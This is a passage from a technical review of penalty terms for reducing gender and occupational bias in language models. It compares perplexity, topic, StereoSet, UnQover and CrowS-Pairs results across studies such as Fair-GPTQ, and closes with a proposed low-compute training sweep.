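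| Sentiment features | 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% | 18.4 | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| Sentiment features | 100 | 17.7 | 10.8% | 4.5% | 18.4 | 22.6% | 3.4% |
| Sentiment features | 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 18.4 | 22.8% | 2.0% |

Both penalties reduced sentiment bias, and a larger weight usually reduced it further. In human ratings of 50 texts per prompt, the sentiment penalty reduced the gap between designers and accountants from 0.333 to 0.056. At equal levels of bias, it also kept more texts on topic than the other penalty.

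### What perplexity misses

At λ = 1 on the news corpus, the hidden-state penalty improved perplexity by 1.7%, but the share of texts that were on topic fell by 28%. On Wikipedia, perplexity improved by 2.6%, but the share of texts that named the occupation fell by 85%. A developer who looked only at perplexity would conclude that the penalty had no drawbacks.

The 1% perplexity budget suggested earlier would not have prevented this. On the news corpus it would allow λ = 10, where the hidden-state penalty cut the share of on-topic texts by 59%, and on Wikipedia it would allow every weight. Computing perplexity only on articles that contain at least one of the listed words does not help much either. When Huang and colleagues did this, perplexity on news went from 18.0 to 17.6, 17.9 and 18.5 as λ rose.

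Perplexity averages over all words, and few of them depend on someone's occupation. Suppose one word in a thousand does, and the model now gives each of these words a probability 20 times lower. That adds about 3 to the loss at those positions but only 0.003 to the average, so perplexity rises from 17.9 to 17.95. Perplexity also uses real text as context at every step. An article about a baker keeps mentioning bread and ovens, which helps a model that has ignored the word "baker", but the model doesn't get this help when it writes its own continuation.

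Huang and colleagues attribute the small improvements in perplexity to the extra training in the final stage. But when they gave the baseline the same number of extra steps, its perplexity did not change significantly, so the cause remains unclear.

The topic measure is imperfect, but it had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of relevance. A projection penalty should damage content less because it removes only a few directions, but perplexity would be just as poor at detecting any damage it does. A sweep should therefore also record whether texts that begin with "the nurse" are still about nursing.

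### When damage looks like fairness

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, found a case where perplexity did reflect the loss in performance. They fine-tuned BERT and Llama-3.2-1B, a next-word model with about a billion parameters, without an embedding penalty. The training text was news sentences of three kinds: those with gendered words swapped, those with gendered words unchanged, and those without gendered words. They tracked perplexity, accuracy on a later sentiment task, and StereoSet scores, where 50 is neutral.

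Fine-tuning BERT on sentences without gendered words also brought its StereoSet score to 50, although these sentences contain nothing that could correct a gender stereotype. The model reached this neutral score by forgetting, and tended to move past it towards the opposite stereotypes. Its accuracy on the sentiment task followed perplexity, not the StereoSet score. Swapped and unswapped gendered sentences raised perplexity equally, so the increase came from fine-tuning and not from the change in gender associations.

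Perplexity was a useful warning sign here because fine-tuning had damaged the model's predictions in general, whereas in Huang and colleagues' models the damage affected only a few words.

Liu and colleagues also tested a common remedy for forgetting, a KL term that penalises changes in the model's output probabilities. At weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the term made little difference to BERT's perplexity or downstream accuracy. It kept Llama from becoming fair, and Llama's perplexity still rose from 19 to 40. They allowed up to 400 epochs of fine-tuning, so a shorter run might do less harm.

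Trhlik and colleagues found that models with better language skills also had higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine small models and 0.75 among sixteen standard ones. A penalty might therefore lower a model's bias score just by making the model worse at language. A fine-tuning experiment needs a control run on the same amount of ordinary text, without the penalty.

### A bias coefficient in compressed models

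Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, apply a penalty to much larger models without retraining them. Their method extends GPTQ, which compresses a finished model by storing its weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. GPTQ works through one layer at a time, rounding some weights and adjusting the rest so that the layer's outputs stay close to the originals. Fair-GPTQ also feeds each layer pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and adds to the quantity it minimises

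α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

W′ is the new weight matrix, and X₀ and X₁ are the layer's inputs for the two sentences. The layer multiplies its inputs by W′, so the term is the squared difference between the two outputs.

This penalty is similar in form to Bordia and Bowman's ‖NB‖², but it uses layer weights instead of word vectors and raw differences between sentences instead of the directions in B. If a single weight w has inputs 1 and −1 for the two sentences, the method minimises 2(w′ − w)² + 4αw′² before rounding, so w′ = w/(1 + 2α). The weight shrinks by 17% at α = 0.1, by 33% at 0.25 and by 50% at 0.5.

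Proskurina and colleagues ran a sweep on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured fairness with UnQover, whose questions give too little information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". For general ability, they used HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a short text.

| α | UnQover accuracy | HellaSwag accuracy |
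|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 62.3% |
| 0.1 | 58.9% | 60.6% |
| 0.25 | 75.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.5 | 39.5% | 54.8% |

Fairness improves up to a certain weight and then falls sharply as the model deteriorates, much as Bordia and Bowman described. The 36-point fall on UnQover is too large to be noise, since five runs at α = 0.1, each with a different sample of sentence pairs, had a standard deviation of only 0.76 points. But any answer other than "unknown" lowers the score, whether the model is stereotyping or confused. The fall coincides with the largest loss of general ability, so it does not necessarily mean that stereotypes returned.

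The perplexity cost varies widely between models. These figures compare Fair-GPTQ at α = 0.1 with ordinary GPTQ, and a CrowS-Pairs score of 50 is neutral:

| Model | Change in perplexity | UnQover accuracy | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +11.2% | 27.6% to 26.7% | 66.6 to 63.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | +22.0% | 32.1% to 36.3% | 68.0 to 67.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +7.8% | 70.1% to 77.8% | 60.9 to 58.7 |
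| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.1% | 14.0% to 26.7% | 60.6 to 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +7.0% | 33.3% to 58.9% | 61.7 to 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | +8.8% | 71.7% to 73.6% | 60.2 to 59.3 |

OPT-6.7B had the largest increase in perplexity and a modest reduction in bias. LLaMA's bias fell further, with almost no increase in perplexity. Proskurina and colleagues recommend validating the penalty weight α in the setting where the model will be used.

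When they paired unrelated sentences as a control, bias did not fall and performance dropped further, so the effect depends on the content of the pairs. Their results on layers agree with Kaneko and Bollegala's. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, applying the penalty to all layers raised accuracy on UnQover's gender questions from 41.3% to 72.7%. Applying it to only a tenth of the layers, whether the lowest, the highest or some of each, gave at most 42.7%, but perplexity rose by less than 2%.

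### Penalties on other quantities

The term "fairness regulariser" can refer to something quite different from a penalty on word vectors. *Self-Debias* trains Qwen3-8B to correct biased steps in its written reasoning. For each training example, the loss uses a margin r, which measures how much more strongly the model prefers an unbiased continuation over a biased one than a reference model does. The regulariser penalises uneven margins, using the index

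J = (Σr)² / (B Σr²)

where B is the number of examples in the batch. Four margins of 1 give J = 1, while one margin of 4 and three of 0 give J = 0.25. Adding −λ log J to the loss therefore stops the model from improving only on easy examples.

The inverted U in its results comes from varying two other settings: the overall weight of the preference terms and the scale of the margins. The score averages six fairness benchmarks and two tests of science and mathematics, so it can fall without any rise in bias.

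Ready-made software does not necessarily include a projection penalty either. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package of debiasing methods for transformers, including two regularisers. One penalises the distance between the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she", so it acts on the gendered words and not on words such as "nurse". At a large weight it would erase a distinction that the model needs. The other rewards the model for spreading its attention over more of the text and uses no word lists. The package offers projection only as complete removal, replacing a hidden state h with h − Σ⟨h, v⟩v, where the vectors v span the bias subspace. Anyone who wants to test a range of weights for a projection penalty has to write the penalty themselves.

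### A cheaper way to run a sweep

None of these studies trained a transformer from scratch with a projection penalty at several weights. Such a sweep would be practical with the small "BabyLMs" that Trhlik and colleagues studied, which learn from roughly as many words as a 13-year-old may have encountered. One version takes about 30 GPU-hours to train, so seven weights with five seeds each would take about 1,050 GPU-hours, compared with at least 17,500 for BERT.

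Trhlik and colleagues applied the same debiasing methods to the low-compute model and to BERT to check whether results from the first carry over to the second. The changes in bias and performance had a canonical correlation of 0.981 between the two models. This statistic uses whichever weighted combinations of the two measures agree best, so it tends to overstate agreement when there are only about eight interventions to compare, but the agreement is still close. Of the four kinds of fine-tuning they tested, a debiasing loss reduced bias the most and also lowered performance the most.

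Their own experiments with models trained from scratch changed only the training text. Removing toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less.

A projection penalty for such a model could combine the choices that have worked best so far:

1. Select sentences in which a neutral word occurs and nothing reveals the person's gender.
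2. Estimate a subspace for every layer from sentences with their gendered words swapped, and update it only occasionally.
3. Penalise the average squared cosine between the neutral words' hidden states and the subspace, over all layers.
4. Train one control with random directions and another without a penalty, on the same text.
5. Measure whether the model still uses the content of the neutral words, as well as its bias and language performance.

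A promising weight would still need testing on a next-word model. Trhlik and colleagues compared BERT with BabyLMs that fill in hidden words, and they caution that such models cannot replace next-word models in this research.
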